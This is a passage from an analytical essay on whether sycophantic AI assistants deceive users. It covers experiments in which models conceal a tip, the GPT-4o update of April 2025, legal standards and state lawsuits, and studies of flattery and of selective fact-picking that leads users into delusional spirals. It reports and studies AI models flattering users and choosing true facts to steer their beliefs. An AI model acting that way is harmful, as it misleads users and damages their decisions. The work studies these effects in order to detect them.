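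Another result from the same scenario makes the models look less calculating. Giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns increased concealment even when concealment would have cost Alpha its gains. The increase was 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, compared with 12 and 9 when concealment protected the gains. An agent that really pursued returns should have become more honest when honesty was more profitable. The models may have been writing what a greedy trader would write. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models hadn't properly processed the payoffs.

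To test where the strategy came from, he compared two conditions. In both, Alpha had an objective and a motive to hide the tip, but in one he also told it to hide the tip. The explicit instruction raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that giving a model a goal isn't the same as giving it a deceptive strategy, and that no experiment he knows of shows a model with a deceptive objective of its own.

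That conclusion matters for whether a model is an independent agent, but much less for whether it deceives. A clerk who lies to a customer because her manager told her to is still lying. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. So if an assistant praised the coffee plan to convince the user, that would still be Case 1, even if it had learned the whole technique from sales manuals.

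His single-author preprint tests two model families, using a fictional trading system with yes-or-no answers. None of the experiments is about sycophancy. They show how to look for an intention to mislead and give some reason to think that models can respond to what a recipient knows, but they don't show that assistants use this ability when they flatter people.

### The observation that would separate Case 1 from Case 2

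For the coffee plan, the equivalent of changing what Amy knows is to change whether praise can affect what the user believes. Researchers would keep the plan and her excitement the same, and add one of these facts:

| Added fact | If the assistant praises to convince her | If her excitement sets off the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Her opinion of the plan depends on this reply | Praise | Praise |
| Her mind is made up, and no reply will change it | Less praise, if anything else favours frankness | Praise |
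| She never believes compliments from an assistant | Less open praise, perhaps with subtler persuasion | Praise |

The model's praise points to Case 1 if it appears when it can convince her and fades or changes form when it can't, and to Case 2 if it stays the same whatever she is inclined to believe.

The added facts could easily change more than her belief. A user whose mind is made up may sound impatient with criticism, which could trigger more habitual praise. A user who will decide based on the reply raises the stakes, and developers may have trained the assistant to be more careful in such cases. Both effects would hide an intention to convince her. Researchers could put the facts in the developer's instructions, where they reveal less about her mood, and use many different wordings. They should also ask the model what it has understood about her, as Shkolnikov did with Amy, and check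 that it rates the plan as weak throughout.

None of the sycophancy studies discussed above has made this observation for praise. Sharma and colleagues varied whether the user liked the text, but not whether feedback could change her view of it. Shapira and colleagues came closest by varying whether the user would see the answer, but they tested only factual questions.

Researchers could also look inside the model. Thormann proposes training a probe to detect when the model represents another person as acquiring a true or false belief, then checking whether that pattern is active as the model finishes a deceptive answer. Researchers would then interfere with the pattern. If this made the model worse at deceiving, the pattern would be helping to produce the deception.

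Parts of this already exist. Zhu and colleagues, whom Thormann cites, found patterns inside models that represent what characters in a story believe, separate from what is true in the story. Yang and colleagues found activations that models need in order to lie on instruction. Replacing these with activations from honest answers made the models tell the truth. The missing step is to show that a model represents how its reply will affect the user's beliefs, and that this representation leads it to write the reply.

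For now, Case 2 is the safer assumption when an assistant praises a plan it rates as weak. A habit of praise is enough to explain the compliment, and it fits better with how readily assistants give way to objections. This assumption applies to ordinary chat. It would be weaker for an assistant trained to sell subscriptions over long conversations, because the training would partly reward keeping the customer convinced.

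## Asking whether the company misleads

An assistant that praises weak plans out of habit doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but the company that trained it might. Suppose a fishmonger keeps a parrot by the till that calls "Fresh today!" at every customer. The parrot deceives nobody in the strict sense. The fishmonger may have taught it the phrase to sell old fish. Or he may have given it seeds for anything that made customers smile, and either never noticed that it praises old fish too, or noticed and left it by the till because business was good.

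If a company wants users to believe undeserved praise, it intends to mislead them. If it knows that its training rewards flattery and releases the model anyway, it may be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. If it doesn't know but would have found out by being careful, it is negligent. If it would have missed the problem even by being careful, it has made an honest mistake.

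Only a company that wants users misled can deceive them in the strict sense. It can do so even though nobody there has read the coffee plan, and so nobody there believes it is weak. A swindler who posts ten thousand letters announcing a lottery win can deceive the people who open them without knowing anything about them. In the same way, a company can intend people with weak plans to think their plans are good without having seen any of the plans.

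The company can also mislead the woman about what the praise is worth. It is in a much better position than she is to know whether its assistant praises nearly everyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's own accounts of one update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, show how a company can release a flattering assistant. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

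OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

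Training can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it. Suppose the main training signal favours a frank reply to the coffee plan, while user feedback favours praise.

| | Frank reply | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 8 | 5 |
| Score from user feedback | 4 | 9 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 80% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Total if each counts for 50% | 6 | 7 |

The scores for each reply stay the same, but the change in weights makes praise the winner.

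OpenAI's standard tests before the launch generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

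By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted users to hold false beliefs. The quick withdrawal is some evidence that it didn't, since a company that intends a result usually tries again when its first attempt fails. But OpenAI wrote both accounts, and a company that did want to flatter its users might still back down once they complained.

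The case for recklessness is stronger. OpenAI knew that assistants can be sycophantic, its own rules discouraged sycophancy, and some testers were uneasy. But the decision-makers were reckless about misleading people only if they realised that this update might do so. A report that the model felt slightly off could have been about its style, such as using too many exclamation marks. The decision looks much worse if anyone in the meeting took the report to mean that the model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

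Negligence fits the published facts best. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues partly traced sycophancy to human preferences. A company that adds users' approval to its training after such a warning ought to check whether the new model flatters them. Since May 2025, no large developer can plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk, so a similar release today would be harder to excuse as an oversight.

In its first account, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests Case 1 or Case 2, but OpenAI published no test that would rule out Case 3.

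### What legal standards ask about intent

England had an offence of obtaining property by deception until the Fraud Act 2006 replaced it. The Theft Act 1968 defined deception as "any deception (whether deliberate or reckless) by words or conduct", so a dealer who assured a buyer that a car had never been in a crash, without knowing or caring whether it had, could be guilty if he was also dishonest. He is like Michael, who convinced Gertrude that a bridge was safe without knowing whether it was.

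The dealer wants the buyer to believe him, but a company that releases a flattering assistant may care only that people keep using it, whether or not they believe the praise. Its recklessness concerns the product's effect on users, which the old English offence fits less neatly than the word "reckless" suggests.

American consumer law judges deception by its likely effect on the customer, whatever the seller intended. Since 1983 the Federal Trade Commission has treated a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". Florida's courts apply the same test, and the Florida Attorney General (2026) quotes it in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

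This test depends on what a reasonable user would believe. A café that advertises the best coffee in the world doesn't mislead customers, because they don't take the claim literally. A company might argue that people treat a chatbot's compliments the same way, which is plausible for "Great question!" but much less so for the woman with the coffee plan, who asked for an assessment and apparently got one. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes wouldn't help her much, because it suggests that errors could go either way, while a sycophantic assistant's errors tend toward what she hopes to hear.

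Florida law also allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so negligence is enough.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. "Effect" suggests that intention is unnecessary, but "purposefully" suggests that someone must be using the technique on purpose. An introductory passage in the Act makes clear that a company needn't intend the harm, but leaves open whether it must intend the deception.

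The table applies each standard to a company's state of mind, on the assumption that every other condition is met.

| Standard | Wants users misled | Knows the model flatters and releases it | Doesn't know, but should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Theft Act 1968 (England, repealed) | Covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| Federal Trade Commission | Covered | Covered | Covered |
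| Florida civil penalties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered | Depends on the meaning of "purposefully" | Doubtful |

A company might also deny that its chatbot's replies are its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, and a chatbot's opinion of a user's business plan is less like something OpenAI would say on its own behalf.

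### From a warning letter to lawsuits

On 9 December 2025, a group of state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies to warn about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which sounds like an aim. The rest of the definition borrows heavily from OpenAI's account of the April update, including the phrase "in ways that were not intended".

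The attorneys general accept that putting too much weight on human feedback can make a model sycophantic without its developer intending it, but they argue that the developer may still be breaking state law. The laws they cite require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, and refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. A company could fail to warn users or sell a defective product without deceiving anyone.

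They asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026. One was to train the people who rate replies to recognise sycophancy, which would address the problem at its source. Another was to notify users who had received potentially harmful sycophantic replies, so that the woman with the coffee plan, for example, would at least know to ask someone else.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, joint letters of this kind have no legal force but put companies on notice. A company that has been put on notice can't later claim it didn't know.

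States soon began to sue chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots, as the first state action of its kind. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. By mid-October, at least eight more states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

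Florida makes the boldest claim about intent, alleging that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users into ever longer conversations, "regardless of truth or safety". Even if that is true, the company's intention is to keep people talking. Being indifferent to whether what they hear is true is closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit than to lying.

The complaint has stronger evidence that ChatGPT flatters people than that OpenAI wanted it to. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer. A former OpenAI safety researcher also examined one man's long conversation about a worthless mathematical theory, and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is much clearer evidence of sycophancy,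 but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission about "disingenuous" replies as though it applied to GPT-4o in general. The admission was about one update, and at least one of the users the complaint links to the model had died before OpenAI released that update.

Florida's legal claim of deception accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, capable and properly tested, of giving it false human characteristics, and of failing to warn users of its dangers. The claim doesn't mention sycophancy. Most of these accusations concern what the company told the public, so the state can pursue them without settling whether the model has beliefs. Florida also claims fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site.

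Arizona connects sycophancy to deception more directly. It alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. On this theory, the user's false belief is about the product. She thinks it is an impartial adviser, and OpenAI knows it isn't. This is more promising than claiming that OpenAI lied about her coffee plan, because a company can know a great deal about how its assistant generally behaves.

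Arizona's description of OpenAI's state of mind is less consistent. Savage Minds' *Defective Products* quotes the complaint as calling ChatGPT "purposely designed to be overly agreeable" and accusing OpenAI of "recklessly introducing" unsafe models. Both could be true, because OpenAI could have intended ChatGPT to be agreeable without intending its users to believe something false.

Oregon's charge is closer to recklessness. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI released sycophantic chatbots "with little regard to the damage" they would do to children. The state also claims negligence and public nuisance, which don't depend on deception. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was committed to working with states on policies for the whole industry, but didn't directly address the allegation that it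 knowingly endangered children.

### How developers classify sycophancy

OpenAI classified sycophancy differently in its two accounts of the April update. In the first, the company promised to "increase honesty and transparency". In a copy of the post cached by Longterm Wiki, those words link to the section on avoiding sycophancy in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec treat sycophancy as a matter of honesty and give it its own rule beside the ban on lying. In the second account, OpenAI lists deception and personality as separate issues that could block a launch, and discusses the flattery mainly as a problem of personality and behaviour.

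Classifying sycophancy as deception wouldn't have stopped the April update. At the time, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

Developers also publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, when they release a major model. In the card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI measured sycophancy and deception under separate headings. It counted a reply as deceptive if the reply misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have run a test it never ran. Anthropic also scores sycophancy and deception of the user separately in its automated audits, and reports the results in its system cards.

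Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) warns against sycophancy when it discusses helpfulness and users' wellbeing. Its rules on honesty are strict enough to cover much of the same behaviour. They forbid even white lies, so Claude may not say it likes someone's dress if it doesn't. They also call for critical engagement with people's ideas instead of "empty validation".

Separate scores make sense for measurement, because a combined score would count the sincere assistant in Case 3 as lying. But praise that contradicts the model's own rating may then count only as sycophancy and never be reviewed as dishonesty. To catch these cases, developers could take the flattering replies from their sycophancy tests, ask the model to rate the same work under a neutral prompt, and report how often the praise and the rating disagree.

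A published rule also creates a more direct way for the company to mislead. If a developer announces that its assistant gives frank feedback when its own tests show that the assistant usually doesn't, the company is making a false claim in its own name, and calling that deceptive doesn't require a theory of machine belief.

### Whether sycophancy is a deceptive design pattern

A dark pattern, or deceptive design pattern, is a product feature that leads people to do things they wouldn't otherwise choose. Examples include a pre-ticked box for travel insurance and a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. The attorneys general call sycophancy a dark pattern and warn that companies could be liable for using it. A study covered by 404 Media lists sycophancy among the new threats that chatbots add to the older patterns.

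The first argument for the label is that the company benefits from sycophancy. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes researchers who found that users prefer sycophantic replies and that these replies drive engagement, which leaves companies little incentive to reduce them. Users don't see how the company chose its reward signals, just as shoppers don't see why a website ticked the insurance box. The company can also change the design, as OpenAI did within days.

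How companies choose between versions strengthens the case. OpenAI's A/B tests compared thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Suppose one version of an assistant does better on such measures because users believe its praise and come back for more, and the company keeps it for that reason. Misleading people then helps explain why that version survived, much as it explains the firefly's false signal. On Krstić's functional view, the design could be deceptive even if nobody at the company discussed flattery.

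One argument against calling sycophancy a dark pattern is that a dark pattern needs a designer. Someone at the travel company decided to pre-tick the insurance box, whereas OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and its model became sycophantic anyway. This is a fair defence of a first accident, but it gets weaker each month that a company leaves a known problem in place, because keeping a feature is also a design decision.

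Defenders can add that users want support, unlike surprise insurance. But wanting encouragement doesn't mean wanting false reassurance. The woman with the coffee plan would probably welcome a kind tone, but she would almost certainly say no if asked beforehand whether the assistant should call her plan excellent whatever it contained.

A better objection is that the label "dark pattern" is too broad to show whether anyone deceived her. CDT (2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, defines dark patterns in chatbots as "deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine user autonomy or well-being", and identifies 37 of them. A design can therefore qualify without deceiving anyone. An assistant that begs a user not to log off may be manipulating her even if she believes nothing false. If sycophancy is a dark pattern, that may be a good reason to regulate it, but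 it doesn't establish that the company deceived its users.

The deception label is most convincing when a company knows about the flattery, profits from it and doesn't tell users. The April update is a poor example, since OpenAI withdrew it quickly. A better example would be a company that tested a franker assistant, found that people made better decisions with it but used it less, and released the flattering version.

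A company that chooses a sycophantic assistant over a franker one may want people misled or merely accept it. The test that Ward and colleagues propose for AI agents works here too. If the franker assistant would suit the company just as well when users were certain to hold the false beliefs anyway, then the company wanted those beliefs for the usage they brought. Companies, unlike language models, leave emails, test results and meeting minutes, which courts can order them to hand over.

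## Judging harm where there is no deception

If the coffee business fails, the woman who resigned to start it loses her salary and her savings, whatever the reason for the assistant's praise. Under the strict definition only Case 1 is deception, but Cases 2, 3 and 4 cost her just as much. People often harm each other without deceit. For example, a doctor who misreads an X-ray and sends a patient home can harm him even though she believes everything she tells him.

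Researchers can therefore find out whether flattering replies do harm by studying the people who read them, without examining what happens inside the model.

### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages and measured how often the replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

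| Messages | Number | Approval by humans | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had found to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | None given | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. A human commenter explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

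The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so 87% is the share of approval only among replies that took a side. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. They ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

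### Whether "49% more often" is a ratio

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The paper's chart for the advice questions labels each model's bar with its difference from the human rate of 39%. The Decoder reads those labels as percentage points, from 38 for the model that approved least to 55 for the one that approved most. The average difference is 48 points, which added to 39 gives the 87% in the table. On that reading, the models approved more than twice as often as the humans, whereas a 49% relative increase would put the model rate at about 58%.

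Cheng and colleagues never say outright whether "49% more often" is a ratio or a difference in percentage points, but it is very probably the latter. The figure is close to 48.7, the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio is impossible for the Reddit posts because 51% is not a multiple of 0%. Reading "49% more often" as a ratio understates the gap for personal advice.

### What a flattering reply did to people's judgement

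Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. Some read a reply that sided with the writer, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users that the writer was in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

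The table shows the difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who received the sycophantic version and people who received the other one. The percentages here are ratios.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
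| Imagined quarrel, with the supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had received the unsycophantic version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it somewhat more. In both the tone experiment and the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to come back to it.

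In the first experiment, some participants read replies in the style of a close friend and others read the same content in a flat, machine-like style, and both styles affected their judgement about equally. A developer who only removes the gushing phrases from an assistant's replies would therefore leave this harm in place. Training a model to sound warm may still matter, because it can change what the model says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports such an effect and measures it by whether a model shifts toward a user's wrong answer.

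The second experiment bears most directly on deception. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery shifted their judgement of the quarrel by about the same amount in both groups, so the effect didn't depend on believing that a person had sided with them.

The live chat is more realistic but harder to interpret. Nobody established who was at fault in the conflicts, so some participants may have been right, in which case greater confidence did them no harm. The researchers also told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap may come from a harsh chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

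This is less of a problem for the imagined quarrels, because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured attitudes and intentions after one exchange. They show that a flattering reply can change what people intend to do about a quarrel, but not how many people later lost a friend.

### The dispute over the human baseline

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans. Meng objected that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

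The objection is a good one because strangers on Reddit have nothing to lose by telling a man he behaved badly at his brother's wedding, whereas his best friend has to see him again. If friends approve as often as assistants do, "more than humans" is the wrong description of what Cheng and colleagues found.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant for advice, editing and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral. Using the judgements of paid online workers instead gave similar results. They leave open how friends and relatives would compare.

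Meng's objection applies to the count of approving replies but much less to the experiments, which compare people who read a flattering reply with people who read a different one. Even if friends flatter just as much, the flattering reply still made participants less willing to apologise. The man also has a warning with his friend that he lacks with an assistant, because he knows his friend is on his side. In the second experiment, the flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the source of the advice as more objective.

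Meng also warns that less sycophantic assistants may seem less empathetic and harder to use. The tone results partly address this concern. An assistant can warmly tell a man that he owes his brother an apology, and in the first experiment warmth didn't weaken the effect of such advice. But participants still rated it lower than approval, so the commercial part of the concern remains.

### How true statements can mislead

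Mary misled John with a true remark, and an assistant can do the same by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose the assistant knows that a coffee subscription in the next town is thriving and that two others have closed. If it mentions only the thriving one, it tells the woman something true but leaves her worse informed about her chances.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies how far such selection can go. In the paper, "delusional spiraling" means that a user becomes extremely confident in an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. One example is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

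One might put such cases down to careless thinking. To test that, the researchers simulated a user who always follows Bayes' rule. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The more confident she is in an answer, the more often she gives it.
2. The assistant comes across some relevant facts.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial assistant picks a fact at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated.
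4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the first version of the simulation, the sycophantic assistant could also invent facts. In a second, "factual" version, it could only choose among true ones.

The coffee plan illustrates the factual version, using the researchers' probabilities. Suppose the plan is weak, and each round brings up two facts. A fact is favourable with probability 3/5 if the plan is sound and 2/5 if it is weak. The woman starts out 50% confident that the plan is sound and says she thinks it is.

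An impartial assistant gives her a favourable fact 40% of the time. A selective one does so unless both facts are unfavourable, so the probability is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64. If she assumes that the assistant is impartial, a favourable fact raises her confidence to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

If she knows that the assistant always selects, good news should raise her confidence only to about 57%. A selective assistant would give her good news 84% of the time about a sound plan and 64% of the time about a weak one, and 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64) is about 0.57.

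| | Impartial assistant | Selective assistant, user unaware | Selective assistant, user knows it always selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of good news about the weak plan | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Her confidence after good news | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Her confidence after bad news | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Her average confidence afterwards | 48% | 53% | 47% |

Her confidence in the weak plan falls on average with the impartial assistant but rises with the selective one. The selective assistant tells her only true facts and her arithmetic is correct, but she is mistaken about one thing, which is how it chose those facts.

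Over many rounds the assistant also follows her doubts, and picks bad news when she sounds worried. If c is her confidence, the chance that she hears good news in the next round is

0.64c + 0.16(1 − c)

At 50% confidence, the chance of good news is 40%, the same as with an impartial assistant. Above about 71%, good news becomes more common than bad. Each piece of good news then makes her more likely to sound hopeful in the next round, which brings more good news. A lucky run early on can be enough to take her past that threshold, since three more favourable facts than unfavourable ones would raise her confidence from 50% to 77%.

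Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This hardly ever happened with an impartial assistant, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic and the assistant could invent facts. Restricting the assistant to true facts made it less common, but it still became more frequent as sycophancy increased, and the rise was already significant when one reply in ten was sycophantic.

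This assistant doesn't fit the strict definition, because it has no view on which answer is true. But it chooses facts for their effect on the user's confidence, so it could count as a deceiver under Carson's looser condition, and Tarsney's effect-based definition would cover it too. However, an assistant that merely had a habit of mentioning whatever she would welcome would pick the same facts and lead to the same spiral.

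These simulations can show that careful reasoning is not a complete defence, but not how many real users spiral. Real people may be more vulnerable for reasons the simulations leave out. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, feeling understood may itself draw people in, whatever the chatbot is agreeing with.

### Whether it helps to know about the flattery

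A user who knows that an assistant praises everyone won't mistake its praise of her plan for its real opinion. So telling people about sycophancy could remove much of the deception, and one might expect it to remove the harm too.

Chandra and colleagues tested this with a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but has to work out how often. Spirals became much rarer. But when the assistant could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals still happened significantly more often than with an impartial assistant. Above 50%, they declined because the user noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the replies, so moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to an informed user than constant sycophancy.

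Combining both remedies still left some risk. When at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic, a factual assistant misled informed users significantly more often than an impartial one did. It was also more dangerous for these users than an assistant that invented facts, probably because it is harder to notice when someone selects among true facts. The remaining increases were small in some conditions, but Chandra and colleagues quote Altman's observation that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

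Real users respond to sycophancy in different ways. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed it compared the chatbot to a yes-man and took it less seriously, while another thought it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* analyses YouTube discussions of AI companions, where commenters widely complained that companions agree too readily. One contrasted them with a husband who disagrees with her.

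Many users don't notice sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of those who received the sycophantic version described the AI as objective or unbiased without being asked, compared with 8% of those who received the other version. The researchers told people only whether a human or an AI system had written the reply. They didn't test a warning that the reply was sycophantic, which would be much more useful to know.

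### Wrongs other than deceit

If a sycophantic reply deceives nobody, the user may still have a complaint. Turner and Eisikovits (2026) argue that the harm is damage to users' knowledge and moral judgement. The user could also complain that the reply weakens her autonomy, meaning her ability to decide for her own reasons, or that it lacks the care an adviser owes her. The table applies all four complaints to the cases that the strict definition leaves out.

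| Complaint | Case 2: rates it weak, praises by habit | Case 3: her enthusiasm changed its rating | Case 4: no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to knowledge | Yes, it keeps back a judgement she could have used | Yes, she hears her own hopes as a second opinion | Yes, the praise tells her nothing about the plan |
| Damage to moral judgement | Yes, if it leaves out other people's side | Yes, if it leaves out other people's side | Yes, if it leaves out other people's side |
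| Weakened autonomy | Yes, unless she knows what the praise is worth | Less clearly | Yes, unless she knows what the praise is worth |
| Failure of care | Yes, and the most serious | Yes | Yes |

Indiscriminate praise damages a person's knowledge even when her plan is sound. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it, because the clock would have shown the same time whenever she looked. Similarly, someone whose assistant praises every plan ends up with a true belief that her sound plan is good, but the praise doesn't give her knowledge of it. She is also likely to trust the assistant again when her plan is bad.

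Case 3 damages her knowledge in a less obvious way. She thinks two parties have looked at the plan and agreed, but she has in effect consulted herself twice. She could still learn something useful in Cases 2 and 3 by asking about the plan with a neutral prompt, but no wording would help in Case 4 because there is no judgement to elicit.

Moral judgement is a better fit for the case of the man who skipped his brother's wedding. He may have had good reason to stay away, but to judge that well he has to consider his brother's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. That omission does the same damage whether the assistant left it out from habit, sincerely took his side, or had no view.

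Some people would defend such replies as emotional support. *When the market asks no price*, an article on chatbots and the market for attention, argues that empathy requires an independent perspective that may differ from how the user sees himself. This claim seems too strong for someone who has just been bereaved and wants comfort rather than a second opinion. It is more convincing for the man with the brother, who has asked whether he did the right thing.

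One objection to the argument from autonomy is that people prefer flattery, and it can seem patronising to say that a reply the user liked undermined her freedom to choose. But participants in the experiments didn't know which version they had received, so their preference wasn't consent to flattery. A woman who writes, "I've checked the numbers and I'm nervous, so just cheer me on" has chosen encouragement, and an assistant that provides it respects her choice. The woman with the coffee plan wanted to know whether to resign, and the assistant gave her praise in place of a reason she needed.

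The autonomy objection is weaker in Case 3. A friend who sincerely agrees with someone's bad idea gives her poor advice, but we wouldn't normally say that he interfered with her freedom, because she heard an honest opinion and made up her own mind. The problem for her autonomy is that she couldn't tell that the opinion echoed her own.

An adviser's duty of care covers Case 3 more easily, because a sincere adviser can still breach it. A financial adviser who gets caught up in a client's excitement and stops checking the figures has failed her, even if he would invest his own money. In Case 4, the assistant resembles an adviser who never opened the client's file. Case 2 is the most serious, because the warning was available and the user didn't receive it.

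One could object that a language model can't have duties to anyone. In that case, the duty may fall on the company that offers the advice, or the model may be judged as a product, which has to be fit for its purpose. A smoke alarm has no duties, but it is defective if it doesn't sound in a fire. How much care a user can expect also depends on what she has asked for. If she wants a birthday rhyme about her coffee plan, for example, she hasn't asked for an assessment of the plan's risks.

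### What deceit would add

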